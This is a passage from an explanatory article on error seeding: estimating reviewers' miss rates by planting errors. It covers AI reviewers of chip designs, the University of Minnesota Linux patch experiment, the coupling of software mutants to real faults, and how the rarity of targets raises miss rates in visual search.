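They chose OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead, which accepted almost no accidental matches. But in 50 reviews that people had confirmed as finding the error, o3 recognised the find only 87% of the time. Correcting for these misses would raise the system's detection rate from 41% to about 47%.

When reviewers give only a verdict, they can be right for the wrong reason, so Mahmud checked all 1,309 cases in which a reviewer had correctly called a design buggy. Two AI judges saw both versions of the design and the failed simulation, and decided whether the reviewer's explanation named the real defect. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the judges labelled false. The explanation was right in 94% of the cases. Counting only those cases as finds would raise the overall miss rate from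 4.3% to about 10%.

The difference is much larger for the weakest reviewer, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but named the real defect in only 41%, so its miss rate is 26% if calling the design buggy is enough and 59% if it must name the defect.

The two judges agreed on 93% of the explanations, but they would have agreed on about 84% by chance because both approved most explanations. Each judge also favored models from its own company by up to 9 percentage points.

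### Clean copies

A reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so a test also needs clean copies, which contain no planted errors and which reviewers check in the same way. Mahmud's correct designs serve this purpose. The first row of the table shows an imaginary reviewer, and the other rows come from Mahmud's results.

| Reviewer | Buggy designs accepted | Correct designs rejected | Both versions judged correctly |
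|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

GPT-4.1 looks better than Claude Haiku 5.5 on miss rate alone, but it rejects more than half of the correct designs. Reviewers often rejected correct designs because they misapplied the rules of the programming language or invented requirements that were not in the specification. Together, the 12 reviewers rejected correct designs 325 times and missed only 59 bugs.

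A reviewer's miss rate can rise even when its overall accuracy improves. When Mahmud told GPT-4.1 to work through the design before giving its verdict, the share of correct designs it rejected fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, and its overall accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. But its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, so a test without correct designs would have made the change look like a setback.

Clean copies also allow a rough correction for lucky rejections. Suppose a reviewer rejects a share r of all designs for reasons unrelated to any bug. The reviewer accepts a buggy design only after overlooking the bug and finding no other reason to reject it, so dividing the measured miss rate by 1 − r gives the share of bugs overlooked. For Llama this is 0.263 / 0.588, or 45%, which is closer than the uncorrected 26% to the 59% found by checking its explanations, but still too low.

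A clean copy may contain natural errors, so an apparent false alarm can be a real find. All 12 reviewers rejected one of Mahmud's supposedly correct designs, and on inspection the design did conflict with its specification. Someone should therefore check complaints about clean copies before counting them as false alarms.

### Removal and consent

The safest way to keep planted errors out of the original is to insert them only in a marked copy. Reviewers can work on the copy, and someone can then transfer their corrections of natural errors to the original. This is harder when testing a live review process without the reviewers' knowledge.

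Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tried such a test on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Developers email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who review them. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu wanted to find out whether someone could slip security flaws past this review. According to an official timeline quoted by Machek (2021) in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, the researchers sent the patches in August 2020 "under false identities".

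Wu and Lu (2020) defended the experiment that December in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*. They say they found three places in the kernel where only one condition was missing to create a security flaw. They then wrote three patches, each under five lines, that fixed a real minor bug but added the missing condition. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and sent a correct one. They also say that none of the faulty patches entered the kernel and that the university's ethics board ruled that the work was not research on human subjects, although they had not consulted the board beforehand. They apologised for wasting the maintainers' time but thought the risk to Linux users justified exposing the problem.

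Other security researchers disagreed, arguing in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter to the conference that had accepted the paper, that the work did experiment on people, namely the developers. The maintainers' anger peaked in April 2021, when another researcher at the university submitted more faulty patches. He said they came from an automatic bug-finding tool, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, did not believe him. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) quotes Kroah-Hartman as writing, "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on." He planned to undo 190 earlier patches from the university and told maintainers to reject new ones by default.

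The loss of trust took up far more time than the three patches had. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the kernel's advisory board had to re-examine 435 contributions from the university. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that 42 of the 190 patches were bad, and maintainers had accepted all of them in ordinary review. These apparently unintended errors are better evidence of what the reviewers miss than the experiment, because three planted errors are far too few to measure a miss rate. Even if reviewers had missed all three, the 95% confidence interval would run from 29% to 100%.

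The researchers later apologised for testing the community "without its knowledge or permission", in a message that Slashdot reposted in *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) calls the project "inappropriately designed".

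Reviewers can consent to planted errors without being told which items contain them. In the discussion below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compares the UMN experiment with the fake phishing emails that employers send to their staff. A senior person authorises those tests, and employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their work. A software project could ask its reviewers to agree to occasional planted errors over the coming year, and give one person a list of the errors and the power to stop a release. Reviewers may read more carefully just after agreeing, so it would help to wait before planting the first error.

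## Whether artificial faults behave like real ones in software testing

Researchers who compare ways of testing software need programs with known faults, but large programs with well-documented real faults are hard to find. Many therefore plant artificial faults and assume that tests that find them will also find real ones. Several studies since 1985 have checked that assumption against faults programmers made by accident.

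### A function and its mutants

The usual way to plant faults in this research is mutation testing. A tool applies fixed rewriting rules to make many mutants, then runs the program's tests on every one. Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

```
function larger(a, b)
    if a > b then return a
    return b
```

Suppose the function larger(a, b) returns a if a > b and b otherwise, and its only test checks that larger(3, 5) is 5. A mutant is a copy of the function with one small change. One mutant replaces > with <, so it returns 3 and the test catches it. Another replaces > with >=. This changes which argument the function returns only when a and b are equal, so the mutant always returns the same value as the original. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and no test can catch it because it is not a fault.

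A mutant with the second line deleted always returns b. It is faulty but passes the test, so the tester needs to add another one, such as larger(5, 3). Google uses mutants mainly in this way. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that shows developers a few uncaught mutants during code review so that they can write tests to catch them.

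The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests catch. The single test above scores 1 out of 2. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, and any that remain would distort a seeding estimate. In the earlier example, reviewers found 40 natural errors and 16 of the 20 planted ones, which gave an estimate of 50 natural errors. If the 4 planted errors they missed were equivalent mutants, the estimate should have been 40.

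### Three meanings of "representative"

Calling artificial faults representative can mean that they look like the faults programmers make. Mutants mostly don't. They tend to change a single line, while Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, note that real faults often affect several lines and need complex changes to fix. A fault's appearance doesn't itself affect whether a test detects it, because a test only runs the code.

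Testing researchers are usually more interested in coupling. A mutant and a real fault are coupled when tests that expose the mutant also expose the fault. A tester who writes a test to catch such a mutant will catch the fault without needing to know it exists.

The seeding estimate needs something else, which is that reviewers or tests find artificial and real faults equally often on average. In other words, the detectability ratio must be 1. Coupling does not guarantee this, and faults can be equally easy to find without being coupled. Suppose a program has 100 tests:

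| | Tests that expose the real fault | Tests that expose the mutant | Coupled | Chance that one random test finds the fault / the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 to 50 | 1 | yes | 50% / 1% |
| Second pair | 1 to 10 | 11 to 20 | no | 10% / 10% |

The mutant in the first pair is a good guide for writing tests but would be far too hard to find as a planted error. The mutant in the second pair would make a suitable planted error, even though it doesn't help in writing a test for the fault.

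### How often tests find each kind

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumptions behind error seeding. They took 17 Pascal programs written by different people for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before it failed, because a fault that rarely causes a failure is hard to find by testing.

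The later summary *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports that both planted and natural errors could be arbitrarily hard to find. It cites this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult. The support is weak, because two groups can both range from easy to very hard and still differ in average difficulty.

The experiment contradicted two other assumptions. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find. This does not undermine the simple seeding estimate, but it makes it risky to group errors by type and assume that those in each group are equally hard to find. Planted errors also sometimes corrected natural ones. For example, if a loop stops one step too early and a planted error makes it run one step longer, the program works and the tests find neither error.

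Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared detection rates directly, using eight C programs. The largest, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults found during testing and use. The other seven were much smaller, and people had invented their faults and planted them by hand. Andrews and colleagues made mutants of all eight programs. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a large pool and recorded what each set found.

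| Program | Known faults | Mutants found, on average | Known faults found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 real | 75% | 77% |
| Replace | 32 planted by hand | 93% | 67% |
| Printtokens | 7 planted by hand | 97% | 63% |
| Printtokens2 | 10 planted by hand | 99% | 93% |
| Schedule | 9 planted by hand | 96% | 66% |
| Schedule2 | 10 planted by hand | 96% | 63% |
| Tcas | 41 planted by hand | 90% | 79% |
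| Totinfo | 23 planted by hand | 99% | 89% |

In Space, the tests found real faults and mutants almost equally often. An average set of tests would have found about 29 of the 38 real faults and 75% of the mutants. With the mutants as planted errors, the seeding formula would have given an estimate of 29 / 0.75, or about 39 real faults. This is direct evidence that the seeding assumption can hold, though it comes from only one program. Individual sets of tests found anywhere from 53% to 97% of the real faults. A set that found 53% of them and the usual 75% of the mutants would have given an estimate of 27.

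How the researchers chose the faults may have helped the two rates match. Andrews and colleagues discarded every mutant that no test in the pool caught, on the grounds that it was probably equivalent to the original program. Some of these mutants were probably not equivalent but very hard to detect, so the remaining ones were a little too easy to catch. The 38 real faults also included only those that somebody had found.

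In the other seven programs, tests found the hand-planted faults less often than the mutants, by 22 percentage points on average. Andrews and colleagues conclude that hand-planted faults are probably harder to find than real ones. If so, a seeding estimate based on them would be too high. But the difficulty may have more to do with how people selected the faults than with how they invented them. The faults' creators had discarded about 38% of their candidates because at least 350 tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. A different selection rule could have left faults that were too easy to find.

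No program in the study had both real and hand-planted faults, so comparing the two kinds also depends on the programs being comparable. Andrews and colleagues offer some evidence on this. A random test had a 14% chance of exposing the average real fault in Space, but only a 3.5% chance of exposing the average hand-planted fault in the smaller programs. The tests for Space were worse at catching mutants than the tests for most of the other programs, so the difference does not simply reflect better tests.

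Sets of 100 random tests missed 23% of the real faults in Space. A fault with a 14% chance of being exposed by each test would almost never escape that many, so some of the real faults must have been far harder to expose than the 14% average suggests. This matters for seeding because the detectability ratio can change with the amount of testing. Suppose each planted fault is exposed by 10% of the tests, while half the natural faults are exposed by 20% and the other half by almost none. A single test finds planted and natural faults about equally often, but 100 tests find nearly all the planted faults and only about half the natural ones.

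### Whether tests that catch mutants catch real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied coupling in five Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. They searched the programs' histories for bug fixes and kept 357 faults that they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. For each fault, they compared the test suite that had missed it with the suite after a developer had added or strengthened a test to expose it. They counted the fault as coupled if the improved suite caught at least one mutant that the earlier suite had missed.

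The Google study used a similar standard for 1,502 high-priority bugs. Its evidence on coupling comes from almost 400,000 mutants. The study is often described by a larger figure, almost 15 million mutants, which comes from a separate analysis of whether developers who see mutants write more and better tests.

Gay and Salahirad applied a stricter standard to 144 faults from the same five Java programs that Just and colleagues used. They called a mutant strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault did, with the same error or failed check.

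| Study | Real faults | Mutants per fault, on average | Faults with at least one coupled mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | 357 | about 640 | 73% |
| Petrović and colleagues | 1,502 | about 270 | 70% |
| Gay and Salahirad | 144 | 222 | 51% |

With hundreds of mutants for every fault, there are many chances for one of them to match it. This is fine for a tester who works through all the mutants, but someone who plants errors chooses only a few and needs to know how likely each one is to behave like a real fault. Only about 10% of Gay and Salahirad's 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to the corresponding fault, even though the tool placed them all in the lines that developers had changed to fix it.

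That 10% depends heavily on the choice of rules. A single rule, which makes a function return a different value of a compatible type, produced 58% of the mutants. About a fifth of all the mutants could not be compiled into a working program. Of those that could, about 12.5% were strongly coupled. Gay and Salahirad suggest dropping the rules that usually produce weakly coupled mutants, which would have removed 81% of the mutants. The one rule with a perfect score produced only two mutants, both for the same fault, so its score is weak evidence.

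The 73% that Just and colleagues found is also less impressive than it looks. In 222 of their 480 comparisons, the improved tests ran lines of code that the earlier tests had not reached. A test that reaches new code catches many mutants there even if it is poor at finding subtle faults. These improved tests caught an average of 28 new mutants, compared with only 2 in the other 258 comparisons, where about 40% of the improved tests caught no new ones.

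None of these studies can provide a detectability ratio. Both Just et al. and Gay and Salahirad included a real fault only if a developer had written a test that exposes it, so the full set of tests finds 100% of the real faults. In Gay and Salahirad's study, the same tests caught 61% of the mutants. Dividing one figure by the other would make real faults look easier to find than mutants, but only because the study left out real faults that no test had exposed.

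In the Google study, tests either caught nearly all the mutants in a given line or missed nearly all of them. Ten mutants in one line therefore provide little more information than one, so it is better to spread planted errors across the program.

### Faults that no rule produces

Just and colleagues examined the 95 faults with no coupled mutant. A new or improved rule could have produced a coupled mutant for 32 of them. For instance, some developers had passed two values to a function in the wrong order, a mistake that a rule could easily imitate by swapping values. The researchers could not think of a suitable rule for the other 63.

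| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 | The developers had to rewrite or modify the method of calculation |
| Code that should not be there | 7 | A special case makes the program stop too early |
| Wrong function with a similar purpose | 5 | The program gets a percentage instead of a cumulative percentage |
| Numerical error | 4 | The program checks whether either of two numbers is zero by multiplying them, but rounding or overflow can make the product zero when neither is |
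| Missing safeguard in one place | 4 | The program reads a value directly instead of through a function that checks whether it exists |
| Broken rule of a library | 3 | A lookup table uses keys that the program cannot reliably compare |
| One particular wrong value | 3 | A table of characters lists Ë under the name for Ê |

Petrović and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of their uncoupled bugs and found no obvious rule for 23. If the sample is typical, that is about 14% of all the bugs in their study, compared with 18% for Just and colleagues. They observe that mutants help check whether a program carries out its algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm.

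A language model could write some of these missing faults, because it can replace a whole method of calculation with a plausible but wrong one. Its mutants might then look more like real faults, and might be coupled to faults that mutants made by fixed rules are not. Neither improvement would show that the mutants are suitable for a seeding estimate, because they may still be easier or harder to find than the bugs programmers make. Asking the model for subtle bugs changes the difficulty without showing how close it is to that of real bugs. Researchers could answer this question by repeating the comparison that Andrews and colleagues made with Space, running the same tests on the model's mutants and on known real faults and comparing how often the tests find each kind.

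### Why a weak correlation does not settle the matter

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 sets of tests and found that those with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that the number of tests could explain this result. A larger set catches more mutants and more real faults, even if mutants and real faults are otherwise unrelated.

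Papadakis and colleagues used 231 real faults from Java programs and 68 from four C programs, and drew 10,000 random sets of tests. When the sets differed in size, most correlations between the mutation score and finding the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. When all the sets were the same size, the correlations fell to about 0.05 to 0.20. They conclude that mutants are relatively unreliable substitutes for real faults in experiments.

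For seeding, this is less damaging than it sounds. Each of their correlations concerns a single real fault, which a set of tests either finds or misses, and luck has a large influence on a yes-or-no result. Suppose mutants were perfect stand-ins, so that a set of tests with a mutation score of 75% had exactly a 75% chance of finding the fault, one with 78% had a 78% chance, and so on. If p is the average score, the correlation would be:

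standard deviation of the scores / √(p × (1 − p))

In Space, the mutation scores of most sets of 100 tests were between 72% and 78%, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. With an average of 75%, the correlation would be 0.023 / 0.433, or about 0.05. If the sets varied in size and the standard deviation rose to 20 points, the correlation would be 0.46. Both correlations are within the ranges Papadakis and colleagues found, although the detectability ratio in this example is exactly 1.

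The same arithmetic may help to explain a disagreement about Space. As Just and colleagues recount, Namin and Kakarla studied the program again in 2011 and found only a weak correlation between the detection of mutants and of real faults. Andrews and colleagues had compared the average detection rates, which can be equal even when the correlation is weak. (Namin and Kakarla also used a different tool to make the mutants, so this may not be the whole explanation.)

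Papadakis and colleagues found that high mutation scores were still useful. Among test sets of equal size, the 10% with the highest scores were significantly better than average at finding 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. The chance of finding those faults rose by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. A tester who writes tests to catch more mutants is therefore likely to catch more real faults, whatever the detectability ratio.

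Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault, which is their most worrying result for planting. They measured similarity with the Ochiai coefficient, which is the number of tests that expose both the mutant and the fault, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers that expose each. It is 1 if exactly the same tests expose both and 0 if no test exposes both. Half of the real faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more, but most mutants were quite different from the fault. Gay and Salahirad also found that many faults have a closely matching mutant, even though few mutants closely match a fault.

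A fault and a mutant can be equally hard to detect even if their similarity is low. In the second pair of the earlier example, the fault and the mutant each cause 10 tests to fail, but no test fails for both, so their similarity is 0 and their detection probabilities are equal. Someone who wants planted errors for a seeding estimate could therefore accept a very low similarity, but would have to check the detection rates separately.

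### From running tests to reading code

These detection rates are for tests, which find faults by running the program. A person reading the code has a different chance of finding a given fault. Hardly any test will reach a wrong plus sign in code that runs only after a rare hardware failure, but a reader may notice it at once. If a program uses the wrong tax rate, every test of an invoice total may fail, but a reader who doesn't know the right rate can't tell that it is wrong. The close match in Space therefore does not show that human reviewers would find its mutants and its real faults equally often.

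Tests can also miss a fault even when they run the faulty code. A wrong intermediate value may disappear before it affects the output, for example if the program rounds it or never uses it. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) reports that when tests checked small parts of a program separately, this almost never happened with real bugs but was much more common with mutants. With real bugs, it happened considerably more often in tests of whole programs than in tests of small parts. Someone reading the code might notice the wrong value where it first appears, so faults that tests miss for this reason are not necessarily hard for people to find. The comparison may understate how often real bugs stay hidden, because bugs that never affect the output are less likely to end up in a collection of known bugs.

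The appearance of a fault does not affect whether a test detects it, but it can greatly affect whether a reader does. A mutant that replaces "and" with "or" may stand out because no competent programmer would have written the line that way. A real misunderstanding usually fits the code around it, since the same person wrote both with the same wrong idea in mind. This difference would remain even if planted errors were chosen so that tests found them as often as natural ones.

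In human review too, selecting planted errors by difficulty changes the miss rate, and equivalent mutants make correct answers count as misses. A human reviewer may also report an equivalent mutant, such as the >= version of the function, as a bug, and that false alarm counts as a find.

The gaps in mutation rules also matter when people do the reviewing. Suppose a program has 100 faults and, as in the faults Just and colleagues collected, about 18% are of kinds that no rule produces. Suppose reviewers find 80% of ordinary slips, whether planted or natural, but only 30% of these other faults. They then find about 71 of the 100 faults. Because they also find 80% of the planted mutants, the estimated total is 71 / 0.8, or about 89. That implies about 18 faults remain, when there are really 29, even though the mutants are exactly as easy to find as the ordinary slips.

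Mahmud's test of AI reviewers on chip designs is closer to human review than the testing studies are, because the reviewers read the code without running it. In the designs that had both a real bug and a mutant, his results give a detectability ratio of 0.96. Even with a ratio this close to 1, the method's estimate would be fewer than 2 of 100 real bugs remaining, when the reviewers had missed between 5 and 6.

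## How the frequency of errors changes the miss rate

People search differently when errors are rare, and they miss a larger share of them. An automatic test, by contrast, runs the same way however many faults a program has. Planting errors makes errors more common, so it can change the miss rate it is supposed to measure.

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error of the kind sought. Psychologists have studied its effect mainly through visual search, in which people say whether each image in a series contains a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. This increase is called the low-prevalence effect.

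At a prevalence of 1%, a thousand images contain only 10 targets, so chance could explain part of such a result, but later experiments support it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes in prevalence alone have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more.

People often look for several kinds of target at once, some much rarer than others. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments with this kind of mix, in which people missed the rarer targets more often. Planting many common errors may therefore not keep reviewers alert to rare ones.

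### Stricter standards and shorter searches

One explanation is that people demand more evidence before answering "present" when targets are rare. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this caution from the ability to see the target. In the theory, each image gives the observer some amount of evidence that a target is there. This evidence averages 0 for images without a target and a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), for images with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The observer answers "present" whenever the evidence is above a threshold called the criterion.

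Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* describes a similar experiment with tools, and its error rates show how the calculation works.

| | Tools in 50% of images | Tools in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.70% | 0.06% |
| Misses | 10% | 31% |
| Threshold | 2.46 | 3.24 |
| d′ | 3.74 | 3.74 |

In a normal distribution, 0.70% of values are more than 2.46 standard deviations above the average, so a false alarm rate of 0.70% puts the threshold at 2.46. A miss rate of 10% means that the threshold is 1.28 below the average for images with a tool, and d′ is therefore 2.46 + 1.28 = 3.74. At 2% prevalence, the same steps give 3.24 + 0.50 = 3.74. The observers could tell the two kinds of image apart equally well, but they had raised the threshold. (The match is partly luck, since each false alarm rate comes from only six or seven false alarms.)

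Raising the threshold reduces the total number of mistakes but increases the number of misses. In 1,000 images containing 20 tools, the old threshold would lead to about 2 misses and 7 false alarms, and the new one to about 6 misses and 1 false alarm. The new threshold is better only if a miss does less than about one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm, which is rarely true when the target is a bomb or a tumour.

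The other explanation is that people give up sooner. After a long run of images without a target, they answer "absent" before they have looked everywhere. This also reduces false alarms, because people can't misjudge an object they never looked at. The calculation above therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Eye tracking can show whether people miss a target because they never look at it or because they look at it and don't report it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students who were looking for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target letter appeared in 10% of the displays. The students missed 32% of the targets. They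 never looked at 18% of all targets, and they looked straight at another 14% without reporting them.

Haste can't fully explain how the frequency of targets changes the miss rate. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the summary of a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Observers gave more false alarms than usual, as a lower threshold for answering "present" would predict, but they did not give that answer any faster. Experiments that mix common and rare targets also suggest that haste is not the full explanation. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* explains that general inattention and early quitting should affect both kinds of target, so they can't account for the extra misses of the rarer kind.

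Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers' thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), and d′ did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had usable data.

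Inattention may also explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and concluded, in the words of their title, that *low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

### Slips of the finger

Fleck and Mitroff suspected instead that observers often saw the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Ten of their 20 observers could press another key to reverse their previous answer, and the other ten could not.

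| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Observers used the key almost entirely to correct misses. After correction, they still missed 10% of rare tools and 4% of common ones. With only ten observers, that difference could be real or due to chance, so Fleck and Mitroff go slightly too far in concluding that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves.

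Fleck and Mitroff's images held at most 18 objects, and people answered in under three seconds on average. Packed bags are harder to search. When Wolfe's group used X-ray images of baggage, observers missed 20% of the targets at 50% prevalence and 46% at 2%. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that in harder searches the prevalence effect persisted even when observers could correct their answers or had to confirm them. Slips therefore explain many misses in quick, easy searches, but not in slow, difficult ones. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips matter much in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

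### Screeners, radiologists and a phone game

Training does not eliminate the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in professional baggage screeners who had just been trained, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The screeners worked through five sets of images, and threats were rare in all but the fourth. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that they found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set and kept some of that improvement in the fifth.

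The best test under working conditions comes from breast screening. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each case went to one radiologist. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer.

| | Ordinary work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
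|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers at work, but all six readers in the laboratory found 7 of those 15. Those 7 were plainly visible to a specialist who expected to find cancers.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that people should try harder with real patients, which would have made the difference in miss rates smaller. But people may also read more carefully when they know someone will mark their answers, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of prevalence. The difference also doesn't seem to come only from a change of threshold. The figures give a d′ of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the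 radiologists were somewhat better at telling cancers from normal tissue in the laboratory.

Some errors are much rarer than 1%, and laboratories can hardly study them because that takes so many images. *The ultra-rare-item effect (2014)* used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each doubling of an item's frequency added about the same number of percentage points to its detection rate.

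The rare and common items in the game were different, though, while Evans and colleagues compared the same cancers at two frequencies. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, and players had fewer chances to learn what they looked like. Both would also be true of rare errors in most real work, so the 27% may fairly describe what happens there even if rarity isn't the whole cause.

### When rarity widens the search

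Under some conditions, rarity has the opposite effect. As Caruso and colleagues recount, David Levari and his co-workers asked people to sort items one at a time along a continuous scale, without telling them whether they were right. When one category became rare, people began to include in it borderline items they would previously have left out. A code reviewer who no longer sees serious bugs might start reporting clumsy variable names as bugs. That reviewer would miss fewer borderline errors but give more false alarms.

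Which way people shift seems to depend on feedback. In later sorting experiments, people widened their definition of a rare category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they were told after each item whether they had been right. This is probably because most feedback on a rare category confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, people who keep answering "absent" may begin to wonder whether they are overlooking something.

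In visual search, removing feedback usually weakens the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Caruso and colleagues estimate that feedback after every image increases the rise in threshold by about 1 standard deviation, though the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9. In one study of road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how much rarity matters in jobs where people seldom learn of their mistakes.

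The effect doesn't require feedback, since Fleck and Mitroff found it without giving any. But they displayed the prevalence on the screen before every set of images, and warned observers that tools would generally be very rare. Radiologists also know that few mammograms show cancer. People's expectations seem to matter more than where those expectations came from. In a simulated mammogram task, misleading feedback that exaggerated the number of misses made people too willing to report a cancer.

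### What planting does to the miss rate

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 code changes, 1% of which have a natural error, and plants an error in another 1,000 of them. The planted errors raise prevalence from 1% to 11%. Suppose also that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, and that the miss rate depends on prevalence roughly as in Fleck and Mitroff's uncorrected searches, so reviewers miss 31% of errors without planting and 19% with it.

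| | Natural errors found | Estimated total | Estimated remaining | Truly remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During planting | 81 | 100 | 19 | 19 |
| After planting stops, still assuming 81% found | 69 | 85 | 16 | 31 |

The seeding estimate is correct during planting because the reviewers find 81% of both planted and natural errors. They also find 12 natural errors that they would have missed without planting. But the 19% miss rate was measured when one change in nine contained an error. Applying it to ordinary work, where errors are rarer, underestimates the number of remaining errors by about half. Correcting the estimate requires knowing something about how the miss rate changes with how common errors are.

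The estimate can also be wrong during planting if the planted errors are of a common kind and the natural ones are of a rare kind. Suppose reviewers find 90% of the common kind but only 50% of the rare kind because they seldom see it. If only common errors were planted and the program had 100 natural errors, all rare, reviewers would find 50 of the natural errors. The estimated total would be 50 / 0.9, or about 56, which implies that about 6 remain when 50 actually do. The detectability ratio would be 0.56 even if the two kinds were equally easy to see when equally common.

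Becker and colleagues had participants search for two kinds of target in 150 displays, with each kind appearing in 10% of them. In another block, they mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, but measured performance only on the original 150. When all the extra targets were of one kind, people found more of that kind and no more of the other. The extra displays had made the other kind rarer, since its 15 targets were now spread over 200 displays.

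In a version with 81 participants, 80% of the planted targets were of one kind and 20% were of another. Detection of the frequently planted kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other kind rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. About half of the participants received no feedback on the extra displays and could not tell them from the rest. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of planting errors secretly. In that group, only detection of the frequently planted kind improved. Among participants who were shown each planted target afterwards, detection of the other kind also seemed to improve a little.

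It is less clear how similar the planted targets have to be to the real ones. Becker and colleagues used letters chosen to share no features. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which people found a rare tool more often if a different tool was common, whereas a water bottle in 44% of the images didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. So planting several kinds of security flaw might make reviewers better at finding other security flaws, but planting spelling mistakes probably wouldn't.

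*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe's group to help people miss fewer rare targets. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of images in which targets were common and giving feedback during those bursts, but it also increased false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. If document reviewers behave the same way, planting errors for one week each year would improve little beyond that week.

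### Planting slowly, and telling people

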